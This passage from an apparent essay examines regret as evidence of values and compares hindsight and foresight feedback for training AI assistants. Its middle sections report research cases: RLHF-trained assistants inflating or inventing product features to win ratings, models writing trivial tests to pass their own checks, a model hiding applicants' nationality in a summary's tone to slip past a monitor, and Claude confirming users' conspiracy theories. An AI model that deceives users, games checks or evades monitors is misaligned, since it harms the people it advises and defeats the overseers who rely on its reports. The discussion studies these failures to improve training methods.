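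Another reader objected that Armstrong's view of these assumptions seems to presuppose moral anti-realism, roughly the view that no facts about value exist independently of what people think or feel. A realist could use the same procedure to estimate those facts, and experiments could then reveal that regret is a bad estimate. On Armstrong's reading, the procedure defines a person's values, so experiments can't refute it, but they can show that it has consequences few people would accept, such as that someone's taste in posters depends on a shop's returns policy. Either way, it matters whether regret changes when the person's values haven't.

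### Predicted regret and felt regret

*Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) reports four studies on near misses. Most people expect to feel worse after missing a train by seconds than after missing it by a long way. In three of the studies, subway riders overestimated how much more regret and self-blame a near miss would cause. In the other, students made the same mistake about narrowly losing a contest. People who missed their trains tended to blame outside circumstances, such as badly posted subway maps, according to innovations-report's *Regrets, we've really had a few*. The researchers concluded that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying insurance they don't need.

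Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that the losers' consolation prize had made regret too easy to avoid in the earlier contest, so they ran a similar game without one. Ninety-two students arranged seven household products by price in two different ways, then picked the arrangement they thought more likely to be right. Some played for $10, and a computer told them either that the other arrangement was correct (a narrow loss) or that both were wrong (a wide loss). The rest only imagined losing. Everyone marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line.

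This time people underestimated their regret. After a narrow loss, the players' average mark was 145.5 millimetres, compared with 104.4 for those who imagined one. After a wide loss, the real and imagined figures were similarly low. The players' behaviour also differed in a later card gamble, in which one bad card would wipe out their winnings. Once they had turned as many cards as they had planned, 78% of those who had really lost narrowly refused to risk another, compared with 33% of those who had imagined it.

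The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers excluded twelve of the thirty players who lost narrowly. These twelve didn't believe some part of the set-up, and they reported less regret, about 95 millimetres on average. Including them would lower the average for narrow losses to roughly 125 millimetres, still above the imagined figure but much closer to it.

Other evidence is mixed too. In Sevdalis and Harvey's *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), people who had made reasonably high offers in a negotiation overpredicted how much they would regret its unexpected failure. In a second study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making*, students predicted how they would feel if their marks were higher than, lower than, or the same as they expected. Most did better than expected, and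 they had overpredicted their joy and marginally underpredicted their regret. So people may not always overpredict regret. They seem to do so mainly when they don't foresee that they will later find a way to excuse what happened.

According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people are generally very accurate about whether a change will make them feel good or bad, but they tend to overestimate how strongly they will react. If the assistant asks Alice whether a room above a nightclub would bother her, it can probably trust a yes. But a floor on acceptable outcomes also depends on how much the room would bother her, and her forecast of that is less reliable.

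People don't easily learn from these errors. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav found that people infer their earlier predictions from their current feelings (ScienceBlog, *After good or bad events people forget how they thought they'd feel*). If Alice feels fine after a disappointing trip, she will tend to remember having expected to feel fine. An assistant meant to correct her forecasts should record them when she makes them, because she can't reliably recall them later.

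Felt regret has a different weakness, which is that people have little to regret when they don't compare their experience with the alternatives. In a 2008 talk described by Medical Xpress (2008), Gilbert said that alternatives strongly affect how much people expect to enjoy an experience, but that people tend not to think about them at all once they are having it. So if Alice spends her week thinking about the beach in front of her, she may feel no regret even though she would have much preferred the lake.

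### Choices that people cannot reverse

*Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) tested whether people are happier with choices they can't change. Harvard students learned to print photographs, then chose one of their two favourite prints to keep and gave up the other. Some had a few days to change their minds, while the rest had to make a final choice. In the half of the experiment that concerned predictions, students expected that being able to swap would make no difference to how much they liked the print they kept.

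Among the 25 students whose actual feelings the researchers measured, those who couldn't swap their print grew fonder of it, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could (p = 0.03). The gap remained about a week after the chance to swap had expired, but by then it was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The students didn't realise what had happened, and both groups were about equally content with the terms they had been given.

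A flaw in this version of the experiment was that the students knew before choosing whether their decision was final, so those who couldn't swap may have chosen more carefully. In a second study, 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose to take home either their third or their fourth favourite. The experimenter told them only after they had chosen whether they could exchange it within the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it an average of 0.7 places higher than before, while those who could exchange it ranked it about the same. When the researchers described the set-up to 89 other students, 66% preferred the version with exchanges, in which people ended up less satisfied.

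There is a statistical objection to experiments that infer a change of preference from rankings before and after a choice, which Chen and Risen have pressed. A ranking is a noisy measure, and a choice provides more information about what the person liked all along. Suppose half of a group really like the Monet four places better than the El Greco, and the other half like the El Greco four places better, but noise has put the two posters next to each other in everyone's first ranking. Each person then picks their true favourite with a probability of 80%. If the second ranking is accurate, it will place the chosen poster above the rejected one by an average of

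$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 4 = 2.4 \text{ places}$$

If half of the people who went on to choose each poster had first ranked the Monet just ahead, the average gap between the two posters in the first ranking was zero. The chosen poster seems to have become much more attractive, even though nobody's taste has changed.

The noise in this example is realistic. In the poster study, 22 of the 60 students took the poster they had ranked lower. But Gilbert and Ebert decided at random, after the students had chosen, which of them could exchange their posters. Any such artefact should affect both groups equally, so it can't easily explain why students' opinion of the poster rose in only one group. The objection is therefore much more serious for studies that only compare measurements before and after a choice than for studies that also randomize something after it.

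The samples were small, all the students came from one university, and several of the results only just reached significance. The researchers also measured liking rather than regret, and someone can like a poster while regretting not having taken the other. Still, the results suggest that an assistant that learns from complaints could draw the wrong conclusions. Suppose it books the same hotel for two similar guests, one on a refundable rate and one on a non-refundable rate. The guest who can still cancel keeps looking for faults and reports them, while the other makes the best of it. The assistant might conclude that the non-refundable booking suits people better, when the second guest has only adjusted to a booking they can't change. Similarly, a patient who was admitted to hospital involuntarily and later approves of it may only have adjusted to what happened.

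Gilbert and Ebert point out that the chance to change one's mind is valuable when a person knows little about the options and might make a dreadful mistake, so they don't conclude that people should avoid reversible choices. An assistant that is new to Alice's tastes is in that position, and it would be foolish to make her bookings final merely because she would complain less.

### Luck and timing

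Alice's regret during the storm is good evidence that she wanted sun. It is poor evidence that she would rather have gone to the mountains given the odds she faced, and no evidence that the decision was a bad one. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for judging a decision by how it turned out.

The pricing game shows how luck can affect regret. The computer's message didn't depend on how well players had arranged the products. Players who lost narrowly were told that the other arrangement was correct, and players who lost widely were told that both were wrong. Neither group had made worse decisions, and both had the same $10 at stake. Yet across real and imagined losses, narrow ones brought much more regret than wide ones (p < 0.001). Players were right that a different choice would have won after a narrow loss, but an observer who used their regret to judge the quality of their decisions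 would have been measuring the effect of the message. Gilbert and colleagues found no such difference in felt regret, so this kind of luck may matter less when people have a consolation.

Regret after bad luck is evidence about the reward $R$ but tells us very little about the planner $p$. In Armstrong's sword example, the two are easy to separate because a coin toss picks the gift, so there is no decision to judge. Most real regret follows both a decision and luck. An assistant can partly separate them by asking Alice whether she disliked what happened and whether, knowing only the odds, she would book it again. The hindsight ratings that developers use to train AI systems mix these two judgments unless someone asks for each separately.

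When the system asks about regret also matters. If the small shift that Richardson and Gilovich found among museum visitors holds for Alice, a system that collects regrets only in the first week will slightly overrepresent trips she took and underrepresent trips she never took. To adjust for this, it could wait to ask, or give slightly less weight to early regrets about things she did. But the difference between her early and later answers wouldn't be enough to show which better reflects what she values.

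### Too much regret and too little

Some of these errors make regret too frequent, and others make it too rare. People often predict more regret than they will feel, because they don't foresee how well they will excuse a bad result. Near misses and the chance to change one's mind also make regret too frequent, as does bad luck if the system takes regret as a sign of a bad decision. Politeness makes people express regret too rarely. They feel it too rarely when they can't reverse a choice, when they blame someone else, or when they never think about the alternatives.

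The damage from each error depends on how the system uses the signal. Suppose one booking in ten conflicts with Alice's values. The percentages in the second and third columns below are invented, and the rest follow from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a conflict once the assistant knows whether she expressed regret.

| Situation | Regret when there is a conflict | Regret when there is none | Chance of a conflict if she expresses regret | Chance of a conflict if she doesn't |
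|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| She predicts her regret before booking | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| The weather is bad | 60% | 25% | 21% | 6% |
| She can't change the booking | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% |

Excess regret mainly makes a traveler's complaint weaker evidence of a conflict. In bad weather, only about one complaint in five reflects a conflict, compared with two in five on an ordinary trip, but her silence means almost the same in both cases. An assistant that refuses any booking she expects to regret will reject many holidays she would have enjoyed, which is inconvenient but rarely does serious harm.

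The no-regret test passes an outcome if the person expresses no regret, which is less reassuring when people may not regret outcomes that conflict with their values. When Alice can't change the booking, the chance that it conflicts with her values despite her silence rises from about 5% to 8%. That increase is modest for a hotel room. It is more worrying for a decision with permanent consequences, where people have the strongest reason to make their peace with the result and the assistant can't correct a mistake.

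## Training AI systems on judgements made after the outcome is known

Regret is imperfect evidence of what a person values, but a judgement made before the outcome is known is also flawed when an AI system helps to form it. When Alice rates her assistant at the end of a conversation, it has just told her what to expect from the hotel. A developer who trains the assistant on that rating partly rewards it for making her hopeful.

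### How an early rating rewards raised expectations

Suppose Alice is choosing between a seaside hotel and an inland guesthouse. The hotel is worth 10 to her if it is quiet and nothing if it is noisy, and the evidence suggests a 30% chance that it is quiet. The guesthouse is reliably worth 5. An honest assistant tells her about the noise, so she books the guesthouse and expects a holiday worth 5. Another assistant praises the hotel until she thinks it is 90% likely to be quiet, so she books it and expects a holiday worth 9. If she rates each conversation by the holiday she expects, the exaggerating assistant scores higher, with 9 against 5, but if she rates it by the holiday she gets, the honest assistant scores higher, with 5 against an average of 3.

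RLHF reinforces exaggeration whenever it earns a high rating, so the assistant can deceive the user without planning to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the result "positive illusion", in which the model invents or inflates good points and leaves out bad ones.

They define the problem in terms of the user's utility once the conversation has ended, at time $k$. In slightly simplified notation:

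$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the user's action, and $r$ is a reward function that scores each moment by her preferences, $\theta$. The sum runs $N$ steps ahead, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later moments count for less. Let $EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)$ be the expected utility if the world is in state $s_k$ and the user acts on what is in her head after the conversation, $z_k$.

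The foresight value averages this over the states of the world that the user believes in:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)\right]$$

The hindsight value averages it over the states that a separate world model considers likely, given its own information $w_k$:

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P(\cdot \mid w_k)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)\right]$$

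The two formulas differ only in whose beliefs they use. Alice's belief $b$ depends on $z_k$, which the assistant has just shaped, so the assistant can raise the foresight value just by talking. If the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, it can affect the hindsight value only by changing what Alice does. The exaggerating assistant gets a foresight value of 9 and a hindsight value of 3, while the honest one gets 5 on both.

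Despite its name, the hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes, not a report of the one that happened, which reduces the effect of luck. If a storm closes the beach one week in ten, it gets a tenth of the weight in the hindsight value of a seaside booking, whereas a traveller who meets the storm may base her whole rating on it.

Hindsight also depends on how long anyone waits. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps can distort the difference in utility between two policies by at most

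$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at any step. This limit shrinks exponentially, but it can start out very large. If each day counts for 1% less than the day before, a rating after a week could miss up to 92% of the largest possible difference, and a rating after a year up to 2.5%. The delay hardly matters for a television, because the buyer finds out what it can do on the first evening. It matters a great deal for advice about a career.

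### Simulating the outcome before the rating

Letting real people suffer the results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Their main task is an online shop with three products, whose features and prices the assistant can see. The customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Each round has three steps:

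1. The customer talks to the assistant and buys one of the products or none.
2. The world model supplies the outcome, for example that the television lacks 8K resolution.
3. The customer learns the outcome and then judges the service.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulates both the customer and the world. In each comparison, the simulated customer visits two shops and picks the assistant that served it better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to fine-tune two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They also trained baseline models with ordinary RLHF, in which the simulated customer judges the service without learning the outcome.

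They measured how well each customer really did with a score they call true utility. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable product is $1,438 scores 0.77.

Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings with one standard algorithm raised simulated customers' average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered their true utility to −0.71. Training with hindsight gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. Tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern. In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The model trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) recommended one for $1,010 whose listing didn't state a resolution,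 and described it as 8K. The model trained with hindsight (RLHS) recommended an actual 8K television for $1,438.

The benefit of RLHS carried over to some other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping tasks and then gave it four standard tests of whether a model makes things up. Its average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS.

The simulator doesn't have to be very good. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small assistant's own model, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. They argue that the simulator's errors don't matter much for honesty, because the assistant can't change them by what it tells the customer. It's true that the assistant can't change the errors, but it can still gain by steering customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly gave Alice's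 hotel a 60% chance of being quiet, the hotel would have a hindsight value of 6, and the assistant would score higher by talking her out of the guesthouse.

The results also depend on how much the customer learns afterwards. Liang and colleagues distinguish partial hindsight, in which the customer learns a limited amount about the outcome, from oracle hindsight, in which the customer learns everything relevant. They report a case where training with partial hindsight failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three available had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and said it was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it and it did have adjustable racks, so a customer with only partial hindsight had no reason to complain. Alice's half-price room is an example of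 the same problem.

### The test with human shoppers

Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people recruited online in the United States. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people dealt with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten with one trained on partial hindsight. The researchers gave each person a requirement and let them ask about the required feature or the price, and the assistant answered with replies generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate measures these returns.

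| Training | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating afterwards | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Buyers rated the two assistants almost the same before they knew what they had bought. Once they knew, the RLHF assistant's rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS assistant's hardly changed. All the later differences between the assistants are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The RLHF assistant's customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. Their first ratings also had no detectable relation to how well they had done (p = 0.47), whereas first ratings of the RLHS assistant were related to how well its customers had done. A developer with only the first ratings would therefore have learned nothing useful about the RLHF assistant.

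This result is strong but covers a narrow situation. The judgements used for training, including those behind the RLHF assistant, came from a language model, so the study compares two kinds of simulated feedback, not the feedback that commercial developers collect. Liang and colleagues checked the simulator against people in ten scenarios, with thirty participants each, and the majority preferred the same shop as the language model every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A simulator that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

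The shoppers' preferences and purchases were also imaginary. The researchers told them what to require in a television, nobody spent money or took anything home, and "regret" meant deciding to return the imaginary purchase. A real buyer may discover that resolution doesn't matter to them, or keep a disappointing television because returning it is a nuisance. People who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so they couldn't regret missing a good one. Both assistants were small, and no group used the model before either kind of training. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from RLHF doing harm rather than RLHS doing good, although utility fell steadily during RLHF training in the simulations.

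The most important limit is that both values are defined with the same $\theta$, so the customer judges by the same preferences before and after the purchase, and hindsight can change only her beliefs. The study is good evidence that hindsight corrects false beliefs about a product, but it offers no evidence about someone whose preferences have changed by the time she gives her rating. To cover that case, the formula would need one $\theta$ for the conversation and another for the rating, and someone would have to decide which to judge the outcome by.

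### Delayed verdicts on real advice

In real use, people don't receive a correct account of what happened. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had to rely on whatever their eight participants found out between their first and second ratings. Their browser extension captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, so most of the advice was not for decisions like booking a holiday.

Ratings other than trust also worsened across the 71 pairs. All 29 changes in clarity and 20 of the 23 changes in accuracy were downward, and all 15 changes in harmfulness were towards greater harm. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them going the same way would be about 1 in 270 million. Yet the reported p-value for clarity is 0.068. A test that compared people instead of conversations would give about that figure if only four people had changed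 their ratings. These one-sided changes may therefore reflect the habits of a few participants.

The interviews are more informative about why people change their minds. Some participants had tried the advice, and others had checked it against websites, other apps or colleagues. One who cooked from a chatbot's recipe needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than she expected, although this wasn't one of the rated conversations. Checking didn't always lower participants' opinions, and one raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after discussing a school project with a chatbot and then reading several papers.

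Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't measure how the tasks turned out. They acknowledge they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew all along. The repeated surveys may also have changed participants' answers. One participant said they had made her warier of the chatbot's flattering tone.

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, covers far more people, but each only once. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using other Claude models to classify them. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation had led someone to believe something false or to act against their own values. In one group of about fifty cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, usually to partners, former partners or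 relatives. Many regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

These people had approved the message when they sent it, so only a later rating would have caught the problem. They felt that the words didn't express who they were, not just that they had a fact wrong. That is closer to what the endorsement test is meant to detect than a missing feature on a television is. This is the best evidence so far that hindsight can reveal more than false beliefs, though it comes from summaries written by a language model, not from interviews.

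About 270 conversations in the sample (0.018%) contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers could find regret only when the user expressed it in the same conversation. They would have missed, for example, a user who sent a message, lost a friend over it and never went back to tell Claude.

False beliefs were more common, at 0.048% of conversations, and users mostly expressed no regret. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, then ended relationships, filed documents or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still believed the theory, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Their lives had got worse, but they blamed the conspiracy. A delayed rating would not have helped, because they could not tell from the outcome that they were wrong. In Liang and colleagues' shop,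 the world model supplies the truth before every rating. Outside it, hindsight corrects a false belief only if events show that the belief is false and the person accepts this.

Users' ratings follow the same division. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, approval was higher than average when the user had adopted a false belief. It was much lower than average when the user had acted against their own values, probably because many of these users were already expressing regret. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

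Commercial systems trained on ratings won't necessarily all become deceptive the way Liang and colleagues' models did. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, the component that stands in for human raters during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Its picks were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as replies chosen without it. Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may explain why its picks were no worse.

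### Approving actions before anyone sees the outcome

A system that acts over many steps may find ways to influence the hindsight rating it is trained on. Suppose Alice's assistant writes a checklist of what a hotel must have, then books a hotel, and Alice later rates the trip against the checklist. Training on her rating rewards the assistant for writing a checklist that any hotel would meet. Knowing the outcome doesn't help Alice detect this, because the hotel really does have everything on the list.

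Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore recommend the reverse of RLHS. An overseer judges each action in advance by how useful it looks, and the system never learns from what the action led to. They credit Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" with a similar aim. Their own method is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises the reward now plus all the rewards expected later:

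$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{later rewards}\right]$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's opinion:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. When it writes Alice's checklist, it gains nothing from making the later booking easier to pass.

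Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model turned a programming task into a set of tests, then wrote code and earned a reward for each test the code passed. Another language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but didn't work properly. Under MONA, it received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for the code wasn't used to train how it wrote the tests. It scored lower on its own tests than under ordinary training, but higher on a hidden set of good tests.

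In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model never named a nationality, but it learned to encode it in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances in neutral terms and an English applicant's identical finances as a cause for concern. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

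In the experiment most relevant to hindsight, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of a second, frozen model using the summary to make the loan decision, instead of on a judgement of the summary itself. The first model still optimised only one step, but its approval now depended on an outcome. It went back to hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, and the second model detected it.

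These tests were small. The two with language models involved only two steps each, and a third used a simple grid, where ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera so that it could score twice. We also learn little from the loan experiment about how good the overseer's approval has to be. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone. The MONA model was protected mainly because it wasn't learning from the later decision.

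### Choosing between foresight and hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to RLHS, which they regard as a remedy for single bad actions, such as telling a customer what she wants to hear. They are concerned with tricks that need several steps. For very capable systems, they think it is safer to keep feedback independent of outcomes and catch single bad actions in other ways, such as by giving overseers better tools for checking an AI's work. Their evidence against hindsight, the experiment with the frozen model, is relevant but indirect, since it involved no customer and nobody who rated the outcome.

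Their method does not solve the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval for its current action. It could do that by making a human rater think the action will turn out well, as Alice's exaggerating assistant did in a single step. If Alice approves bookings in advance based on what the assistant tells her, MONA will train it to exaggerate as readily as RLHF does.

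Judgements made after the outcome is known are therefore better for training than earlier ones when a system makes a single recommendation and the relevant facts soon come to light. Training on them becomes more dangerous as the system gains control over what happens between its advice and the person's judgement, including what the person finds out. A shopping assistant that only answers questions has little of this control, but one that also handles the delivery, the returns and the customer survey has a lot.

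Advance approval can only be as good as the overseer's forecasts. Since people often misjudge how strongly they will react, an overseer will reject some holidays that Alice would have loved and approve some that she will hate. The system also can't learn a good plan whose merits the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant, made by DeepMind's program AlphaGo. In early 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and monitoring could catch most tricks. They recommended it where even a low rate of hidden failures would be intolerable.

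Developers can choose from a range of ways to produce approval, which Farquhar and colleagues describe. At the cautious end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help her finish the job herself. More often, she estimates how useful the step would be if the AI carried on. Further along, she finishes the job herself in a simulation and scores the result. At the far end, she lets everything play out in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. RLHS resembles the simulation version, which Farquhar and colleagues warn rewards an AI for nudging the person into completing a trick without realising it. The buyer of the $950 dishwasher did something similar.

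They also consider letting the overseer consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, in which people bet on how well an action will turn out. This would reduce her forecasting errors without showing her the outcome. But traders profit by predicting the score, whatever produces it. In the loan experiment, some traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and bet that it would lead to a high reward. The overseer would see only the market's confidence, so she would unknowingly reward the trick.

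## Why being glad later does not show that an outcome was acceptable

Hindsight helps when it corrects a false belief, as it did for the shoppers who learned what they had bought. But living with a choice can change whom a person loves and what she values, so she may later judge it by preferences she didn't have when she made it. Philosophers have studied this mostly through life-shaping choices, such as having a child or leaving a family. In some of their cases, a person knows the facts, thinks clearly and is sincerely glad she made a choice she should not have made.

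### Harman's argument against relying on future gladness

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with a choice she faced one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. That seems to be good reasoning, and people often choose between jobs in the same way.

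She then applies it to a case Derek Parfit made famous. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a child. She is so young that she would give the child a bad start in life, though the child's life would still be worth living. If she waited several years, she would have a different child and could give that one a better start. The girl knows that if she has a child now, she will love him and be glad he exists, so she concludes that she should conceive now. This seems to be bad reasoning.

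Harman uses "glad" to describe a preference rather than a cheerful mood. A person is glad of a choice if, all things considered, she prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise. She regrets the choice, in Harman's sense, if she has the reverse preference.

Harman sets aside cases in which the gladness is defective. A drug might make someone choose terribly and feel delighted about it, or misleading evidence might persuade an explorer that an expensive expedition was worthwhile. Nobody would treat that sort of gladness as a reason to take the drug or set out. The young mother's gladness isn't defective, because she has no false beliefs about her son and loving him isn't a lapse of judgement.

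1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it, and that preference will be reasonable and not due to misleading evidence.
2. If a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and reasonably expects to be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what matters, she should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

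Harman calls the second premise Reflection for Desires and argues that it is false. She accepts the first premise, though someone might object that love has distorted the mother's judgement and that she ought to prefer whatever would have been better. Harman thinks it is reasonable for the mother not to wish she had waited, even if she admits that her life would have gone much better and that she would have loved another child just as much. But that preference depends on her love for her son, who doesn't exist before she conceives. The preference becomes reasonable only after the choice, so it can't justify the choice.

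Reasonable preferences can change even if a person learns nothing new. The principle is still tempting because a similar one may hold for beliefs. The truth doesn't change between Monday and Friday, so it makes sense to defer to the beliefs of a later self who knows more.

A defender of the no-regret test could reply that it implies only that the outcome would be acceptable, not that the girl should conceive. This weaker claim also avoids a contradiction. The original reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting, because if she waits, she will be glad of the child she has in her twenties. Two outcomes can both be acceptable, however. Harman also rejects a weaker principle of this kind, on which the girl can reasonably prefer now what she will prefer later. She argues that waiting would be so much better for the girl that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and that an ordinary fourteen-year-old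 can see this.

Harman is judging a choice, though, while the no-regret test is used to judge outcomes. A hard-up family with a much-loved child could be an acceptable outcome of an unreasonable choice. But the mother's gladness doesn't show that the outcome is acceptable, because she would probably be glad of her son whether the family was getting by or close to destitute. If she would be glad in 95% of acceptable outcomes and 95% of unacceptable ones, her gladness is no evidence of which kind this is.

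Harman's other main example, which is more contested, concerns parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. They can expect to be glad of the decision, because they will love the adult whose character deafness has helped to shape. Some deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured them conclude that nobody should cure deaf babies. Harman thinks parents should choose the implant because deafness limits a life more than it enriches it, which many deaf advocates deny. Her criticism of the argument from gladness doesn't depend on that view. The argument relies only on the fact that deafness shapes who someone becomes, so it would apply equally however good or bad it was to be deaf. People who think deafness is no worse than hearing therefore need a different argument.

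She does not conclude that people should ignore future gladness. Her reasoning about the paper was sound because a single fact, that working would be better, explained both why she would be glad and why she should do it. Gladness usually has a source like this, so it is normally a good, though not conclusive, reason to think a choice is right. Harman lists several things that can defeat it:

- The gladness would be unreasonable.
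- It would rest on misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for someone.
- It would come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The last of these seems to apply to another of her examples, a recruit to the army reserves who doesn't mind being lazy now but will come to value the toughness and respect for authority that the army instils. Someone who relies on her future gladness is reasoning badly if she knows that one of these conditions holds, but if she has no idea that it does, she is reasoning well and may just be unlucky.

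Alice's gladness after a holiday is usually fair evidence that her choice of hotel was acceptable, because few people become so attached to a hotel that they can't regret booking it. Gladness is much weaker evidence for decisions about children, careers or where to live, because those decisions create the attachments people later use to judge them.

### Wallace on loving what a bad decision produced

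Harman argues that it can be reasonable to be glad of a bad choice. R. Jay Wallace thinks that love can leave a person unable to regret such a choice. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his book, he defines all-in regret as a preference that something in the past had been otherwise, which commits the person to changing it if she could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, and nobody can hold both towards the same thing at once.

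Wallace argues that affirming something can commit a person to affirming whatever was necessary for it. The young mother affirms her child's existence, and the child would not exist without her decision to conceive, so she is committed to affirming that decision. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. In his *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), he welcomes Niko Kolodny's comparison of it to the way intending an end commits someone to intending the necessary means.

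People who are glad about something aren't always glad about the events that led to it. They can be glad that firefighters carried out a rescue without being glad that there was a fire. Wallace calls this conditional affirmation because it takes the fire as given. He thinks love for a person is normally unconditional and extends to the events that brought the person into existence.

Those events can be much worse than an unwise pregnancy. People devoted to expensive pursuits, such as academic philosophy, are committed to affirming the unjust social conditions that made those pursuits possible. For all anyone knows, the people they love would never have existed without some atrocity in the distant past. Wallace accepts that attachments can commit people to affirming things that don't deserve it, and calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

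A man whose wife's ancestors met while fleeing a famine may be unable to regret the famine, because without it she would not have been born. If not regretting an event were enough to make it acceptable, he might have to call the famine acceptable. Wallace avoids this conclusion by separating regret from justification. On his view, the young mother's inability to regret her decision to have a child does not justify that decision after the fact.

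Wallace's critics doubt that loving a child rules out regretting the decision that led to the child's birth. Véronique Munoz-Dardé points out that a visitor can admire the mosque at Córdoba and be repelled by its history. A parent might likewise love a child but be undecided about whether the events that led to the child's birth should have happened. Wallace admits that he can't show this attitude to be incoherent, but he finds it unrealistic for human beings. The no-regret test has a problem either way. If Wallace is right, the young mother can't regret her decision, however bad it was. If his critics are right, the test might give different verdicts on two mothers who made the same bad decision, because one of them tolerates mixed feelings better.

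The wording of the question also matters. Wallace allows that the mother can wish she had been able to have the same child when she was older. She can also feel pain at what was bad about the decision without wanting to undo it. She might therefore say yes if asked whether she has any regrets, even though she would say no if asked whether she would change her decision.

### Williams on regret and justification

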